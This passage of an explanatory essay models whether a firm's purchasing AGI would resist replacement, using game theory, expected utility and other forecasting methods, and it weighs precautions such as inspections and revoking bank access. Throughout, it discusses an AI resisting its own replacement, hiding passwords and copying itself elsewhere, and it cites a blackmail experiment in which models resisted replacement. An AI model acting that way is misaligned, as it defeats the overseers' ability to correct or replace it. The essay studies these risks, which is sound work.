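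Most of these figures are judgements, but we can calculate the one from game theory. Suppose the AGI assigns a utility of 10 to keeping its job, 6 to an orderly handover and 0 to resisting and getting caught. The firm can pay £1,000 for an inspection that would detect and undo any resistance. If it doesn't inspect and the AGI resists, the firm loses £20,000.

The AGI would resist if the firm never inspected, but not if it always did. The only stable outcome is for the firm to inspect 40% of the time and the AGI to resist 5% of the time. Resisting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the AGI, the same as an orderly handover. Skipping the inspection costs the firm 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,000 on average, the same as inspecting, so neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

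The 5% depends only on the firm's costs. If the AGI valued its job more, the firm would inspect more often, but the AGI would resist just as rarely. A model of the AGI alone would not show this. The calculation assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's costs and utilities, which is probably not quite true of a furniture maker and its first AGI.

#### Averaging

The average of the four forecasts is 20%, or 26% if EU theory counts twice. At 20%, skipping the inspection would cost the firm £4,000 on average, so it should inspect. But if the AGI knows that the firm will certainly inspect, game theory predicts that it won't resist, so the forecast changes once the firm acts on it.

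The average also hides how much depends on whether the AGI's goal extends beyond its present job, which is what the firm most needs to find out. If the firm learned that it doesn't, the 50% from EU theory might fall to almost zero, and the average would fall to about 7.5%. This supports Bales's suggestion that research on an AGI's goals may be worth more than a better formalism.

In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a related method called cluster thinking. He contrasted it with sequence thinking, in which someone builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. A cluster thinker works out what to do from each of several perspectives and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. No single perspective can dominate just because the stakes would be enormous if it were right.

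Suppose a fifth model gives a 1% chance that the AGI will copy itself elsewhere and eventually do £1 billion of damage. If the firm accepted this estimate in an expected-cost calculation, the resulting £10 million would outweigh everything else it cares about. A cluster thinker would treat the estimate as one reason for caution among several. This keeps the firm from basing its decision on a single speculative number, but it could also lead the firm to underreact if the fifth model is right.

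#### Keeping only shared conclusions

The four models don't agree on whether the AGI would resist being replaced. EU theory, informal goal-directedness and game theory all suggest that it is less likely to resist if the new system would pursue the same goals equally well. Predictive processing suggests the same if the AGI's predictions are about the firm's costs, but not if it predicts that it will do the buying itself.

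In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, most AI models resisted replacement even by a model with the same goals, which counts against this seemingly robust conclusion. Some of them doubted what they were told about the replacement's goals, so the conclusion may still be correct for an AGI that believes the firm. But the experiment shows why Orzack and Sober were right to worry about treating agreement between predictive models as proof.

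Keeping only the conclusions that all the models share also leaves the firm with little to act on. It learns that matching the new system's goals to the old one's may help, but not whether to pay for an inspection. Consulting more models will leave it with even fewer shared conclusions.

#### Giving each model its own questions

In 1966 Levins described several ways that models can fit together. Some describe the same thing in different ways, and their results can be compared. Others deal with different aspects of a problem. Models can also be nested, so that one explains the assumptions of the next.

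The models of the purchasing AGI fit together partly in this last way. The selection model and the persona account help explain which goals training is likely to produce. EU theory takes those goals as given and predicts when resistance would serve them, and game theory takes the AGI's utilities as given and adds the firm's response. Averaging a model of how goals arise with a model of what follows from them would make little sense. If the firm had instead bought Drexler's separate services, it would have to ask different questions, such as whether the others would still work after it replaced one.

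Which model is most reliable can also depend on the circumstances. If the AGI has already handed over to new versions at a hundred similar firms, its record there is probably the best guide. If it now controls the firm's bank account for the first time, that record is much less informative, and the models of goals and incentives should count for more. This method's weakness is that somebody must decide when each model applies. A forecaster who wrongly classes a new situation as routine may never consult the most suitable model.

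#### Acting safely under all the models

The firm could also choose a plan that works whether or not the AGI resists. An inspection costs £1,000 and prevents a loss of £20,000 if the AGI resists, so it pays for itself on average if the chance of resistance is above 5%. The firm could therefore inspect without settling whether the chance is 10% or 50%. Even if the chance were 1%, inspecting would lose the firm only £800 on average.

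But precautions can conflict. A month's notice will help an AGI that treats the handover as part of its job to do it better, but it also gives an AGI that wants to stay time to prepare. The firm can avoid most of this conflict by removing the AGI's access to the bank account and backing up the records before it announces the change. This is harder if the firm still needs the AGI to pay suppliers during the handover.

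The firm also has to decide which possibilities to guard against, since someone can always imagine a worse one. Thorstad points out that a tendency to avoid shutdown mostly matters at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. It helps explain why people might be unable to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that the system would try. A firm that expects its AGI to hide passwords therefore needs more evidence before it prepares for the AGI to take over the timber trade.

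The safest plan here is also cheap, so the furniture maker doesn't need a precise forecast. The choice would be much harder if the only precaution were to give up the AGI altogether. The firm would have to decide how much to trust each model, because giving up the AGI could cost it more than the resistance would.
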